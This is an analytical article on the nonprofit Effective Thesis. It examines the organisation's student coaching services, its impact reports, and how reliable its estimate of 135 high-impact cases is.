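# Effective Thesis: what its impact reports show about steering students toward AI safety and other priority research

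## What does Effective Thesis do, and why does it focus on the choice of thesis?

Effective Thesis is a small nonprofit that helps university students choose thesis topics and plan careers in fields it considers important for the world. Its services are free and mostly online. David Janků founded the organisation in July 2017 with help from members of the Czech Effective Altruism Association, according to Effective Thesis' *Our Mission*. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and most of the organisation's funders, advisers and early users came from it.

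Effective Thesis' home page, *Make your thesis matter*, features four research areas: AI safety (making AI systems behave as intended and avoid serious harm), global health, animal welfare and biosecurity. In earlier years the organisation also steered students toward AI governance, food security, forecasting and global priorities research (the study of which problems most deserve resources).

### The argument for advising at the thesis stage

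The argument starts from work that students already do. Janků and Kulveit, reviewing the project's first year in May 2018, noted that most European universities require a dissertation for every degree from bachelor's to doctorate. A supervisor guides the student, a committee checks the result, and the university pays for both. The current version of Effective Thesis' *Our mission* puts the time at 300 to 600 hours for an undergraduate or master's thesis and sometimes more than 6,000 for a PhD. Yet many students struggle to find a topic. Someone who helps a student choose a better one directs all those hours of research toward it, and only has to provide the advice.

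The larger claim is that an early thesis topic often leads to a PhD topic, which in turn shapes what a researcher studies for years. In the 2020 report from Effective Thesis, Janků called the PhD a "lock-in point" in many disciplines, because changing direction becomes harder once a researcher has built up specialised knowledge. Effective Thesis is therefore interested in students who have not yet chosen a PhD topic. Janků was less sure exactly when to reach them, since some choose in the last year of a bachelor's or master's degree. It was also unclear how strongly supervisors and faculty rules push students toward mainstream subjects.

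Effective Thesis mainly wants to redirect people who would become researchers anyway. Most of them will work at universities, which have far more posts than EA research organisations. Effective Thesis therefore thinks its approach could grow, with governments and universities paying the salaries.

In 2018 the project had three aims: to change students' trajectories, to produce extra research cheaply, and to acquaint supervisors with EA ideas. By the time of Effective Thesis' *Impact Evaluation* (2021), the stated goal was to influence whole research careers, with the thesis as a means. This gives the organisation more to prove, because the value of 300 hours of work on pandemic preparedness doesn't depend on what the student does afterwards. To show that it has redirected a career, the organisation has to show that the student stayed with the early topic and would not have found the same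 path without help. Janků suspected in 2020 that people deeply involved in EA could often get similar advice from their own circles.

### Do researchers stay with their first topics?

For the claim that they do, the organisation cites one study. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, traced 14,715 physicists through articles in the American Physical Society's journals from 1976 to 2009. Every article carries subject codes, which fall under 67 broad topics. For each physicist with at least 16 papers, the researchers calculated how much weight each topic had in the first eight papers and in the last eight. They then compared the two sets of weights, g_i (early) and g_f (late):

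J = 1 − (g_i · g_f) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_f‖)

J is 0 if a physicist worked on the same topics in the same proportions at the start and end of their career, and 1 if the two periods share no topics. For example, J is about 0.29 for a physicist whose first eight papers all concern superconductivity and whose last eight are split evenly between superconductivity and magnetism.

Most physicists had a low J, and the share at each value fell exponentially as J rose. Complete changes of field were very rare. The pattern held when Jia and colleagues used six or ten papers instead of eight, and when they compared only people who published at similar rates.

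So research interests persist, but the study doesn't show whether a thesis topic causes the later focus. It has no data on theses. It starts with physicists' first published papers and has no information on how they came to those subjects. A student with a lasting fascination for superconductors would probably write a thesis on them and keep studying them even if the thesis had no influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find students who were forced onto a different topic by chance, such as a supervisor's sudden departure, and see what they worked on ten years later.

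The sample also makes careers look steadier than they are. A student who left research, or who moved into biology and published elsewhere, would usually have fewer than 16 papers in these journals and so be excluded. Moves like these matter most to Effective Thesis, which counts a student's switch from pure mathematics to economics among its successes.

Two further findings complicate the idea of a lock-in. Physicists returned more often to subjects they had studied recently than to those they had started with, and when Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, large changes of subject became rarer than in the real careers. So people drift and tend not to go back, though they move mostly to neighbouring subjects. Jia and colleagues reproduced the overall pattern with a simple model in which a scientist starts at a random point on a line and wanders left or right. If careers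 work like that, a student who starts in a different place will tend to end up in a different place, as Effective Thesis hopes. But the model takes the starting point as given, and nobody has tested what happens when an adviser changes it. The preference for neighbouring subjects also suggests that a coach will find it easier to move a computer scientist toward AI safety than to move a historian there.

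Effective Thesis fairly describes the study as only "some evidence" that researchers stay close to their initial topic. The causal claim rests on the organisation's own judgement and its students' reports.

### From a list of topics to coaching

The first version of the service was a website. Janků and Kulveit's team asked EA organisations for research questions, wrote a description of each, and let students filter them by discipline. The organisations were to advise students who took up a topic. After almost a year, 12 students were working on topics from the list, and the team expected each to spend 200 to 300 hours on the thesis. The budget was £5,400, or about £450 for each of these "trajectory changes".

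That figure excludes the team's labour, about 1,500 hours, or 125 hours per student. Even at £10 an hour, this would add £1,250 to each case. No one had yet seen a full trajectory change, as only two of the interviewed students had finished. Both were looking for jobs in AI safety, but they had also taken advice from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and Janků and Kulveit acknowledged that the thesis's influence was hard to judge.

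They were frank about what had gone wrong. A Google grant worth up to $10,000 a month in advertising had not brought in a single student who wanted one of the topics; posts in EA Facebook groups and word of mouth worked better. The list itself had deeper problems:

- Leading research organisations had little time to propose topics, so the list leaned toward the interests of those that did, with a surplus of questions on wild animal suffering.
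- Many questions were interesting but too large for a master's or even a doctoral thesis.
- Students often could not find a suitable supervisor for a topic.
- Students had little experience of research, and so were poorly placed to pick from a list in the first place.

Kulveit suggested replacing the list with individual coaching, in which an adviser would learn about a student's situation and propose suitable directions. One economist, who had supervised undergraduates at two English universities, disagreed that the list was a mistake. The economist commented that a similar list had worked well there, and argued that it suited applied projects with a particular dataset.

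Coaching gave students information and encouragement but no supervision or money, as Janků noted in the 2020 report. In late 2021 and early 2022, Effective Thesis partly filled these gaps by introducing a database of possible supervisors, a database of PhD funding, a newsletter of openings for early-career researchers, and an online community. It also launched an award for student theses, which put more weight on a well-chosen question and careful work than on a positive result. In *Exceptional Research Award by Effective Thesis (ETERA)*, Janků counted 35 submissions in autumn 2022. Reviewers read 25 of them, and ten won a main prize or a commendation.

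In 2025 Effective Thesis launched two fellowships: a four-week course for students still choosing a topic, and a three-month placement on a research project proposed by an outside mentor or organisation. The placement revives part of the 2017 design, since students again choose from a list of questions written by other people. But staff now vet each project and a named mentor comes with it, which addresses two of the faults that made the original list fail. An eight-week accelerator now serves students who are still undecided.

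### What happens to a student

During the years the reports cover, a student applied through the website and then discussed possible directions with a coach. The coach suggested reading and, where it seemed useful, introduced the student to a researcher in the field, who might comment on a proposal, take a single call, or mentor the student through the whole thesis. Effective Thesis also invited everyone who applied for coaching to join the online community. It still offers one-to-one advice on a rolling basis, according to its *Key Services*.

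Effective Thesis sent students feedback forms one month and 12 months after their thesis deadline, asking what had changed in their research focus and how likely the change would have been without the organisation. It could take two or three years to learn whether advice had affected a student's career.

Fellowship applicants choose one or two projects and complete a test task. Staff interview promising applicants and pass them to the mentor for a final interview. Effective Thesis' *Fellowship* describes a commitment of about ten hours a week for two or three months, usually unpaid. The summer 2026 round took applications from 1 May to 3 June and began on 15 July. Projects vary widely. One fellow studied how to tell whether farmed shrimp are unconscious after stunning, and another studied the economics of *Sargassum* seaweed in the Caribbean.

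The accelerator takes three to eight hours a week, including a group discussion, and participants finish with a thesis proposal and a career plan. Staff run some groups online. In others, a "campus director", often a student, leads four to six people at a university through the same curriculum. Effective Thesis says on the programme's page that strong participants may receive further mentoring. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, it reported that the previous cohort had rated the programme 9.5 out of 10 for likelihood to recommend, but it did not state how many people answered.

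### Leadership and reports

Janků, the founder, first looked for a successor in 2020, when Effective Thesis advertised a half-time project manager's post at $1,450 a month, but stayed for six years in total, according to the organization's *Meet our team*. When Effective Thesis advertised for a new executive director in March 2023, it had eight employees, five of them close to full-time, and six long-term volunteers. Joël Christoph was executive director from July 2023 to August 2024, and the organization's *About us* lists a staff of three from that period.

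As of November 2026, the executive director is Christine PX Tan. She has five colleagues, some of whom the organisation had advised as students. Janků sits on the board. The autumn 2026 accelerator cohort runs from mid-October to early December, and the organisation plans to recruit more campus facilitators in early 2027. It claims on its website to have supported more than 2,000 students and coached more than 500. Joel Christoph had already given a coaching figure of over 500 in an appeal for donations written after leaving the post of executive director, so that figure gives little idea of recent activity.

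The organisation's main reports are these:

- **May 2018:** the first year, from mid-2017, under the list-of-topics design.
- **Early 2019:** August 2018 to January 2019, the first months of coaching with its own grant.
- **2020:** students who applied in 2019, with some examples from 2018.
- **July 2021:** applicants in 2020 and success stories collected since June 2020, together with totals for the whole life of the project.
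- **2022:** June 2021 to June 2022, the first year with a paid team and the wider set of services.

Effective Thesis appears to have published no full evaluation since then, although the 2023 job advertisement for a new director listed an impact assessment every six months among the duties. The fellowships and the accelerator therefore have no published outcome data comparable to the coaching figures.

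## What did the reports find, and where did Effective Thesis say it fell short?

The ratings are hard to compare from year to year because Effective Thesis changed how it collected evidence between 2019 and 2022. At first Janků interviewed students soon after their coaching. The organisation then relied more on feedback forms, and in 2022 it surveyed the users of all its services together. None of the reports compares the students it advised with similar students who received no advice.

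### The first interviews

Coaching replaced the list of topics in August 2018. A volunteer coach, usually a researcher from the EA community, spent about an hour with each student, normally in a single call. In Effective Thesis's May 2019 update, Janků counted 111 applications in the first five months. About a third were very weak or came from people he could not help. Another third of applicants stopped replying. The rest, about 37 people, used the advice and then had an "impact interview" with him.

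These students rated the coaching about 7.3 out of 10 for usefulness. They put its "counterfactual impact" on their plans at about 50%, meaning roughly that half of the effect would not have happened otherwise. Both figures leave out the two-thirds of applicants who never reached an interview. The students also gave their ratings to the person who had arranged the free help, and most had not yet finished a thesis.

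A third of them found general advice on a research direction most valuable, a third advice on academic careers, and a third guidance on a topic they already had. One reader was surprised that so few chose advice on a research direction, since knowledge of EA research directions is what distinguishes Effective Thesis from a university careers office. Janků replied that some students could probably have had equally good career advice from their university but happened to get it from Effective Thesis first. He gave the project less credit for those cases in his own assessments.

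Janků judged how good each student's change of plan was and how much of it Effective Thesis had caused. The results looked log-normal to him, with many small values and a few very large ones. The very large values came from students who intended to become researchers and had substantially changed their focus, mainly because of the coaching. He concluded that a few cases account for most of the project's impact. This may well be true, but it rests on one person's ratings. If he multiplied the two judgements together, the multiplication itself would have made the distribution more lopsided.

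That conclusion shaped the June 2020 report, which gave no average ratings for the 173 people who applied in 2019. Instead, Janků described six students as examples of significant impact. Of all the applicants, Janků had been unable to help 92 or had found their applications very weak, 14 had stopped replying, and 67 had used the advice and reached an interview. Fewer students stopped replying than in the first months, but more than half of the applicants got little or nothing from the service.

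### The student who left pure mathematics

One of the six held an honours degree in pure mathematics from the University of Sydney, with an average mark of 96.6 out of 100, and had already published a paper. She asked Effective Thesis how to do the most good with a research career. It coached her and gave her reading on AI safety and global priorities research, and she tried some AI safety work. She also spoke to people at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, including the economist Phil Trammell. She then decided to do postgraduate study in economics so that she could move into global priorities research.

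She estimated about an 80% chance that she would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics. She said the main benefit was that the process "forced me to really spend time thinking about my options". She also learned from the reading that global priorities research excited her much more than AI safety did.

This is good evidence that coaching can change a decision. She described a specific choice, explained what had moved her, and named the alternative she gave up. But she gave the 80% figure herself, soon after making the choice, and a student so able and interested in doing good might have reached the same conclusion a year later. We also can't tell from her account whether the move was worthwhile, because she had not yet done any research in the new field.

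Effective Thesis's influence varied across the other examples. A doctoral student in environmental science began working with ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and thought there was about a 30% chance of doing similarly useful work anyway. A medical student raised more than $50,000 for influenza research and spent six months at Stanford on a fellowship that, Janků noted, the student had planned before contacting the project. For a law student he wrote only "counterfactually 40 %", and a reader asked whether this was the chance of choosing the same topic anyway or of hearing about EA anyway.

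### Feedback forms in 2021

Applications stayed flat in 2020, at 174. Janků blamed organisational changes and a lack of outreach. The changes had to do with funding. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020) explains a $20,000 "exit grant" to Effective Thesis. The fund's managers liked much of its work but thought that volunteers might run it better than one full-time manager. The grant gave Janků six months to scale the project down or find other funders. In July 2021, the same fund paid for a larger professional team.

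Effective Thesis (2021) reports that about 500 people had applied since the project began, but only about 104 had reached their thesis deadline and received a feedback form. Of the 44 who returned it, about 15, or a third, named help with choosing a topic as the main benefit. More than half of those 15 thought there was at most a 40% chance that they would have changed direction without that help. The other two-thirds of respondents had received contacts, career advice, or help refining their own ideas.

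There was much less evidence on careers. The 12-month form went to about 100 people, and 15 answered. Twelve of them answered the question about career changes, and four of those credited Effective Thesis with more than half of the influence on their change. Janků said there was too little data to draw conclusions. He planned to use personal emails and calls in future, mainly to reach students who had returned the first form. This would bring in more answers but leave out people who had never replied, who may have had less to report.

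The same report found that, among applicants who had wanted to become researchers and were at least a year past their deadline, 33% were still on track for a research career and 40% were not. Staff could not tell for the rest. The 40% is a concern because Effective Thesis' strategy depends on advising people who will become researchers anyway, although there is no figure for comparable students to compare it with.

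### The 2022 survey

In the summer of 2022, Effective Thesis sent a survey to 549 people who had either used one of its services in the previous 12 months or had applied for coaching earlier and reached their thesis deadline in that period. It received 97 responses, or about 18%. Staff also interviewed some users and searched lists of prizewinners, fellows and grant recipients for familiar names.

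Effective Thesis counted 501 new applicants, 188% more than the 174 in 2020. But the 2020 applicants had all applied for coaching, which was then the main service. The 501 include 207 people who signed up only for the newsletter, the database of supervisors or the online community, all launched since then. Some of these people only subscribed to the newsletter. The number of coaching applicants rose by 69%, to 294.

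The 69% rise in applications is still a real gain after two flat years. But it coincided with a larger team, and applications show only that people wanted help.

Of the 97 respondents, 72 had applied for coaching, and 32 of these had submitted their thesis. The rest were still guessing how their thesis would turn out. The newsletter had some of the best results. About half of the 47 subscribers who answered had used something in it. Some had won places on research fellowships, and one had found a job at the Global Priorities Institute. Two-thirds said they hadn't heard of most of the opportunities anywhere else, which surprised the staff, who had expected other newsletters to cover them.

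Effective Thesis pointed out that the ratings for a single service may reflect help from other services. The survey asked how much "Effective Thesis" had helped in various ways, and many people had used several services at once. Users of the supervisor database who said they had gained useful career advice, for example, may have been thinking of their coach.

### Contacts and career advice more than topics

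Effective Thesis promises above all to help students choose a better topic, and this is where it most persistently reported falling short. In 2019 the most common problem for students was that suggestions were too vague to use. Janków's team had already replaced the topics on its website with general research directions for each discipline, yet he still thought specific topics would do most to raise the project's impact. In 2020 more students found a specific topic through coaching, but he doubted whether this was the service they needed most.

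The 2022 survey gave him further reason to doubt it. Students rated coaching highest for making contacts and for career advice, and lower for refining a topic or choosing a new one, a result the staff called surprising. For example, Jin Qian, a doctoral student working on wildlife practices in China's food systems, asked for comments on her PhD proposal. Her coach gave them and also told her about the Animal Welfare Fund, which then paid for a separate project on wild animal advocacy. She thought she probably wouldn't have heard of the fund otherwise.

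The high rating for contacts may not hold for all students. Effective Thesis had put only 24% of its coached students in touch with an expert. Either many respondents came from that 24%, or they counted the coach as a new contact.

To improve its help with topics, Effective Thesis planned workshops on finding research questions of a suitable size and considered more intensive coaching. It also considered asking researchers for the most important open problems in their fields and publishing the answers, but had not started.

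The award for student theses in autumn 2022 produced a little more evidence. Reviewers scored coached students higher than the others on the likely impact of their work and on progress in the field, but lower on rigour and novelty. Janků took this as an indirect hint that coaching leads to better ideas. The evidence is weak because each of the 25 reviewed theses had only one reviewer, and students who sought coaching probably cared more about impact from the start. In a separate feedback form, four of 12 entrants said Effective Thesis had influenced their choice of topic, but they did not say which of its services had done so.

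### Reaching people outside effective altruism

About 60% of the people who used Effective Thesis in 2022 were already considerably engaged with EA, meaning they had spent significant time on its ideas or in its community. Around a third had little or no contact with it. At least half of coaching applicants had heard of the service through EA channels. Effective Thesis concluded that it was acting mainly as an internal service for the movement.

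This was partly Effective Thesis's own choice. After a first year of online advertising aimed outside the movement, Janků turned to EA conferences and student groups. In 2019 he planned to keep that focus because committed members seemed to benefit most. A year later he argued for the opposite because he suspected that they needed the help less. In the first months of coaching, only about a third of applicants had been very involved in EA. The reports changed how they labelled involvement, but the share of applicants already involved in EA seems to have grown.

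Applicants who had never heard of EA also did worse after applying. In 2021 Effective Thesis found that 47% of them dropped out before their first call, compared with 26% of all applicants. They made up about 26% of applicants but none of the 36 "best cases", the students whom staff judged both promising and strongly influenced.

The dropouts explain only part of the gap. Newcomers would still have made up about 19% of the people who stayed, so one might expect about seven among the 36. Effective Thesis suggested that redirecting a career takes some prior commitment to EA principles. Staff who shared those principles may also have been quicker to see promise in students who already held them. The count is also slightly odd because the law student described in 2020 said he first learned of EA through Effective Thesis. Staff presumably removed him from the list later or classified him differently.

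As a remedy, the team interviewed researchers and community organisers from 26 non-English-speaking countries and compiled almost 500 contacts who might reach talented students. It also hired a communications director with experience in higher education. It planned to advertise thesis help, which any student might want, and to mention EA later, if at all. Effective Thesis had some success in reaching students outside the countries where most of the EA community lives. In 2022, 45% of coaching applicants came from the five countries that account for 69% of the community.

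### Supervisors, funding and the online community

Two of the 25 survey respondents who had used the supervisor database found someone through it. One found a PhD supervisor, and the other found a mentor for work outside a thesis. Respondents thought they could have got much of the same help with supervision elsewhere. The staff called this striking, because the database is meant for finding supervisors.

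The database proved more useful to other organisations. Several research training programmes used it to find between 5% and 30% of the mentors they needed. Effective Thesis had no detailed plan to improve the database for students, but it considered training the mentors and creating an internship that would pair them with students for three to six months. The internship idea resembles the fellowship it launched in 2025. In November 2022, Effective Thesis also published a guide to choosing a PhD supervisor, which is listed on the EA Forum's *Effective Thesis* page.

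Eight respondents had applied to funders listed in the funding database, and most of them thought they would have heard of those funders anyway. Effective Thesis also asked the most-clicked funders, who knew of at least seven applicants who had found them through its website. Three of those applicants received money. Anyone could open the database without registering, so Effective Thesis knew little about who else had used it.

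The online community had 168 active members, of whom 37 answered the survey. Most respondents had made no new connections there, and they rated it only slightly useful. Some liked that it made them feel less alone with their subject, while others complained that too few people took part. The platform was about three months old at the time, so the result may reflect a slow start. Effective Thesis planned to test new ways of getting members to talk to each other.

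### Ways it might do harm

Effective Thesis also named three ways it could make things worse: by giving poor advice, crowding out similar projects, or damaging the reputation of EA. To guard against poor advice, it asked outside experts to comment on its articles and vetted the researchers it introduced students to. To avoid crowding out other projects, it kept in touch with people running similar programmes and promised to publish where it thought new ones would be most useful. It also avoided the EA label and presented itself as a source of help with particular research directions, so that poor work by a student would not reflect on the movement.

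Poor advice is the most serious of these risks for students. The mathematician left a field in which she clearly excelled, and if she had turned out to be an average economist, the move would have been a loss for both her and mathematics. None of the published survey results up to 2022 cover harm. Effective Thesis said that its next form would ask directly about negative effects, but no results have appeared. Such a question would help only with the risk of poor advice, since students can't observe whether a rival project failed to start. It would also miss people who had a bad experience and ignored the survey.

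### What it has published since 2025

Effective Thesis now publishes totals and individual stories. On its success stories page in 2025, it claimed that more than 500 students had been "supported in impactful research" and that their research had been "implemented" in more than 30 countries. By May 2026 it claimed to have supported more than 2,000 students "across all services", gave 500 as the number coached, and said the research had been "disseminated" in those 30 countries. In November its claim about countries was simply "30+ countries reached".

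These claims are quite different, because implementing research requires someone to act on it, whereas a country could count as "reached" if one student there applied. Janků had received applications from 34 countries in 2019 alone. The jump from 500 to 2,000 seems to reflect a broader definition of support more than sudden growth.

The success stories page listed theses by subject, including Chloe Dempsey's on whether Chinese consumers want cultured meat and Tom Houlden's on spending to prepare for pandemics. The list shows that students finished relevant work, but not what they would have written without help, which the older reports tried to find out.

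The 9.5 out of 10 rating that Effective Thesis quotes for its accelerator has the same limitation, because people can be very happy with help they could easily have found elsewhere. One entrant for the 2022 award gave Effective Thesis 10 out of 10 for career advice, but only 3 out of 10 for how hard it would have been to get the same advice another way. Participants leave the accelerator with a written thesis proposal, so staff could ask them a year later whether they wrote that thesis.

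## How reliable is the estimate of 135 high-impact cases?

The estimate of 135 starts from nine students who applied between June 2021 and June 2022. Staff judged that Effective Thesis had strongly influenced each of them, then multiplied the nine by 15 to allow for similar students they had not heard from. The calculation appears in *Activities and Impact Evaluation*, Effective Thesis' report for that year, and the report's cost figures depend on it.

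### How staff chose the cases

Janků had believed since 2019 that a few students accounted for most of the project's impact, so staff listed those students and left out smaller benefits. They considered how much Effective Thesis had influenced each student and how promising the student's path looked. They judged the path by the importance of the topic and the student's aptitude for research.

Some of the students had said in the survey that they gained a lot they could not easily have found elsewhere. Others had told staff personally that the help mattered. When staff recognised a name on a list of prizewinners or grant recipients, they asked that person how much Effective Thesis had influenced them.

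Staff sorted the cases into two groups. Short-term cases show an immediate effect, such as a new research focus, a mentor or a grant. In long-term cases, the help still seems to influence the student's path nine months or more after graduation, usually at least a year after it was given. Staff left out people who had changed direction so much, for instance by moving to a different cause, that the early help probably no longer mattered.

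Applying that rule took some judgment. Koen Schoenmakers, one of the published examples, found a research agenda on the website and wrote his undergraduate philosophy thesis on a topic from it. The website also led him to read about a Stanford laboratory, where he later worked on biosecurity. He thought this had probably helped him in the interviews, but found the effect hard to evaluate because he didn't know which candidate he had beaten. By 2022 he had changed cause, accepting a PhD place in moral psychology at Harvard, although he believed the Stanford position had helped him get in.

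To keep the standard constant, several staff members checked whether any new case looked weaker than the previous year's. But they were judging the results of their own work. They had also searched harder for cases than before, which may partly explain the rise from 11 new cases in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Eight of the 15 students said Effective Thesis had helped them change direction or settle on a topic. The other seven had gained something else, such as an internship or funding.

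### The calculation

Effective Thesis reached 135 in three steps:

1. Staff counted **nine** short-term cases among people who had applied during the year. Two more of the year's new short-term cases had applied earlier, so they set those aside.
2. They multiplied by **five**, because only 21.6% of "engaged" users had answered the survey.
3. They multiplied by **three**, because 67% of the people helped that year had a thesis deadline after 1 June 2022 and, on the staff's reasoning, had not yet had a chance to report anything.

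They then found that 19 of 36 earlier short-term cases had become long-term cases, a conversion rate of about 53%. At that rate, 71 of the 135 would become long-term cases. Effective Thesis had spent about $160,000 over the year, or roughly $1,200 per short-term case and $2,250 per long-term case.

Using the exact rates instead of rounded ones lowers the estimate only slightly, from 135 cases to about 126. The report is also slightly inconsistent, giving 134 estimated cases and 16 new ones in its summary but 135 and 15 in its body.

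The small starting number matters more. Each of the nine students stands for 15, so if staff misjudged one, the total falls by 15. The 95% interval for the true average behind a count of nine also runs from about four to 17, so the estimate could lie between about 60 and 260 even if both multipliers were exactly right.

### Students whose theses were not yet due

The factor of three is the weakest step. It assumes students report to Effective Thesis only once their thesis is due. The earlier feedback forms worked that way, but the 2022 survey went to everyone who had used a service in the past year. Of the 72 coaching applicants who replied, 40 had not yet submitted a thesis. Those 40 could still report a new topic or a useful contact, and staff could count them as cases. Jin Qian, whom staff chose as an example, was still working on her PhD.

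Effective Thesis did not state how many of the nine students had submitted their theses. If all of them had, high-impact cases might tend to emerge late, and some multiplier would make sense. If some were still writing, the survey had already reached both finished and unfinished students, and multiplying by three counts the unfinished ones twice. Either way, a small increase would be reasonable, because someone halfway through a thesis may benefit more later. Without the factor of three, the estimate is 45.

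### People who did not reply

The factor of five assumes that people who ignored the survey were about as likely to be high-impact cases as those who answered it. Effective Thesis had assumed nearly the opposite a year earlier, when Janků guessed that there was "little impact hidden in the non-responding cases" because satisfied users were more likely to reply. Dropping the factor of five on that assumption leaves 27 short-term and about 14 long-term cases, at a cost of roughly $5,900 and $11,000 each.

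There is some evidence for the 2021 view. All nine cases came from the survey. If the factor of five is right, another 36 students like them could have replied but didn't. Staff searched lists of prizes, fellowships and grants for such people, yet added none from that year's applicants. But recent students had had little time to win anything, so the search could easily have missed them.

Other evidence suggests that some high-impact cases were among the people who did not respond. Janků acknowledged in 2021 that even some of the people with the best outcomes had not returned the long-term form, and that closer follow-up might uncover more cases. In 2022, people whom staff classed as engaged replied only slightly more often than everyone else. Coached students counted as engaged if they had been in touch with an expert, newsletter subscribers if they had opened a link, and community members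 if they had posted something. The gap would probably have been larger if those who benefited most were much keener to reply, though opening a link is weak evidence that someone benefited.

Effective Thesis conceded that 135 was "perhaps still a bit inflated" and left readers to decide by how much. By July 2021, staff had found 36 high-impact cases among about 500 applicants since the project began, or 7%. The 135 cases would be 27% of the 501 new applicants in 2021–22, or 46% of the 294 who applied for coaching. For the 27% to be right, staff would have to have missed about three in four cases earlier, or the services would have to have become several times more effective. At the old rate, 501 applicants would produce about 36 cases, so a few dozen is a better-supported figure than 135.

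The table shows how much depends on the two multipliers. Every row uses the 53% conversion rate.

| Calculation | Short-term cases | Long-term cases | Cost per short-term case | Cost per long-term case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 135 | 71 | $1,200 | $2,250 |
| Exact rates | 126 | 67 | $1,300 | $2,400 |
| Without the factor of three | 45 | 24 | $3,600 | $6,700 |
| Without the factor of five | 27 | 14 | $5,900 | $11,000 |
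| Observed cases only | 9 | 5 | $17,800 | $34,000 |

### How many effects last?

The conversion rate is a little too high because the group of 36 includes five students whom staff discovered only in 2022, when they already qualified as long-term cases. Those five could not have counted as failures, and a student whose early progress had faded before staff heard about it would never have entered the group. The other 31 were short-term cases from earlier reports, of which 15, or 48%, lasted. Using that rate would reduce the 71 long-term cases to 65. The published numbers are also off by one, since 15 and five make 20 rather than 19.

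The rate for newer students could be higher. When staff ranked the 31 cases by impact in 2021, the 13 students who had applied between July 2018 and July 2019 placed 22nd on average, compared with 10th to 15th for the other periods. If later students were stronger, more of them may have stayed on course. But the 48% comes from people whom staff knew and had singled out as promising, and it may not hold for students included in the estimate only by extrapolation.

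"Long-term" also covers a fairly short time. A student can qualify nine months after graduating, when a PhD may have barely begun.

### Is the cost an upper bound?

Effective Thesis argued that its costs per case were upper bounds, because it could not trace everyone who used the website without signing up. Karolina Sarek, for example, found the organisation Charity Science Health through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship. The site had 18,723 new visitors during the year, and about a quarter of them stayed for more than a minute, so it probably influenced some people staff never heard about.

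But the cost is an upper bound only if these untraced cases outnumber the ones that the multipliers wrongly added, and a few anecdotes aren't enough to show that they do. Effective Thesis also described its estimate as "up to 135" cases, and if it produced at most 135, each cost at least $1,200.

The spending figure is also low, because it leaves out the time of four volunteers and because salaries were unusually low for the first three months. The 2018 figure of £450 per student similarly left out the team's labour. Effective Thesis expected to need $316,200 the following year to continue its services and run research workshops. The cost per case would nearly double unless the extra money produced more cases.

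Staff assumed that each long-term case meant "a couple of extra years" of research on an important problem, worth at least ten times what it cost. This is the wrong comparison for most of the students, because Effective Thesis aims to help people who would become researchers anyway. For them, the gain is how much better their research is than what they would have done otherwise. The estimate also counts each student as a whole case, even if the student saw a fair chance of taking the same path without help. At $11,000 per long-term case, the coaching could still be good value, since two years of a researcher's salary costs far more. That depends on how much better the new topics are than the old ones, which none of the reports measured.

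### Blind reviews of student theses

The Exceptional Research Award provides some evidence that doesn't rely on students' own accounts. It was open to theses submitted to a university between January 2021 and September 2022, and offered $1,000 for a main prize and $100 for a commendation. Staff screened the entries for relevance and sent 25 to outside experts. Reviewers and students did not know each other's identities. Each reviewer spent up to four hours on one thesis and marked it out of ten for rigour, novelty, progress in its field and promise of a positive impact. Reviewers judged each thesis against those from the top 20 or so programmes in the field.

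Coached students scored higher overall, as Janků reported. They got higher marks for promise and progress but lower marks for rigour and novelty, which is roughly what one would expect if coaching steers students toward more important questions without making them better researchers. But students who already cared about impact might have earned the same marks without coaching.

The sample is too small to settle the matter. Seventeen of the 35 entrants had received coaching, so there were probably about a dozen reviewed theses in each group. One harsh reviewer could shift a group's average, and each reviewer read only one thesis, so there was no second review that might have revealed the harshness. Reviewers mentioned this problem most often when Effective Thesis asked them how to improve the process.

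Differences in degree level might also explain part of the result. Master's theses scored best on progress and promise, while the four reviewed PhD theses excelled in novelty. Rigour generally rose with degree level. If more of the coached students were doing master's degrees, they would have shown much the same strengths and weaknesses without coaching. But this wouldn't easily explain their higher overall scores, because overall scores also tended to rise with degree level.

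Coached students won awards at almost the same rate as other entrants (five of 17, compared with five of 18). They won four of the six main prizes but only one of the four commendations. Few entries concerned AI, so the results provide little evidence about coaching in that field.

The award does provide some evidence about non-response. Only three of the 17 coached entrants had filled in the 2022 survey, and at least three of the four coached students who won main prizes had not. Some of the others may have fallen outside the survey's dates, and coaching may not have influenced them much. Still, some very capable students clearly didn't reply, which makes it hard to believe that the survey found nearly every case.

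### What a funder thought

The EA Infrastructure Fund had reason to be more sceptical than Effective Thesis's staff, since it was choosing between many projects. It gave the organisation a $20,000 "exit grant" in 2020, then $239,200 in 2021 to cover a year's costs, including the equivalent of three full-time salaries. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) gives the reasoning of Michael Aird, the guest fund manager who evaluated the 2021 application. Aird considered the work and impact to date "decent but not amazing". He thought the need was real, the track record reasonable for such a small budget, and the plans "pretty good". He would decide whether to recommend more money based on progress.

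This verdict is more cautious than the 2022 estimate would suggest, though Aird gave it before that year's work took place. The grant is only modest evidence of quality, because the fund approved 71% of applications in that round, excluding those that applicants withdrew or managers rejected without a full evaluation.

Effective Thesis acknowledged that Aird later commented on the 2022 report before publication, but its staff took responsibility for any errors, and his comments are not public. He had also partly developed one of the workshops they hoped to run, so by then he was not entirely an outsider. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) covers the fund's grantmaking from January 2022 onward but discusses only a selection of grants from 2023, none of them to Effective Thesis. According to the EA Forum, Effective Thesis has also received $15,000 from another grantmaker, the Survival and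 Flourishing Fund.

### A different way to count

Holton and Yagudin faced a similar problem when they assessed AI Safety Camp, which places people interested in AI safety in research teams with a mentor. Only 24 past participants, about 10%, answered their survey, so they also looked up the careers of all 101 participants in three earlier camps. Among survey respondents, 17% said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment work. The career search suggested that about 8% of participants had plausibly changed course because of the camp, which is about half the survey figure but five times the 1.6% obtained by counting every non-respondent as unaffected. Effective Thesis could run a similar search, since it knows the names of its applicants. The camp's cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher isn't directly comparable with a cost per high-impact case, because a student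 can become a case by finding a mentor or a grant. The assessment also has weaknesses. The camp commissioned it from Arb Research, whose directors were former participants, and it had no comparison group, so Holton and Yagudin had to judge which participants would have entered the field anyway. If Effective Thesis had more suitable applicants than it could coach, it could choose among them by lottery and look up both groups a few years later to see how many students go into the same research without coaching.

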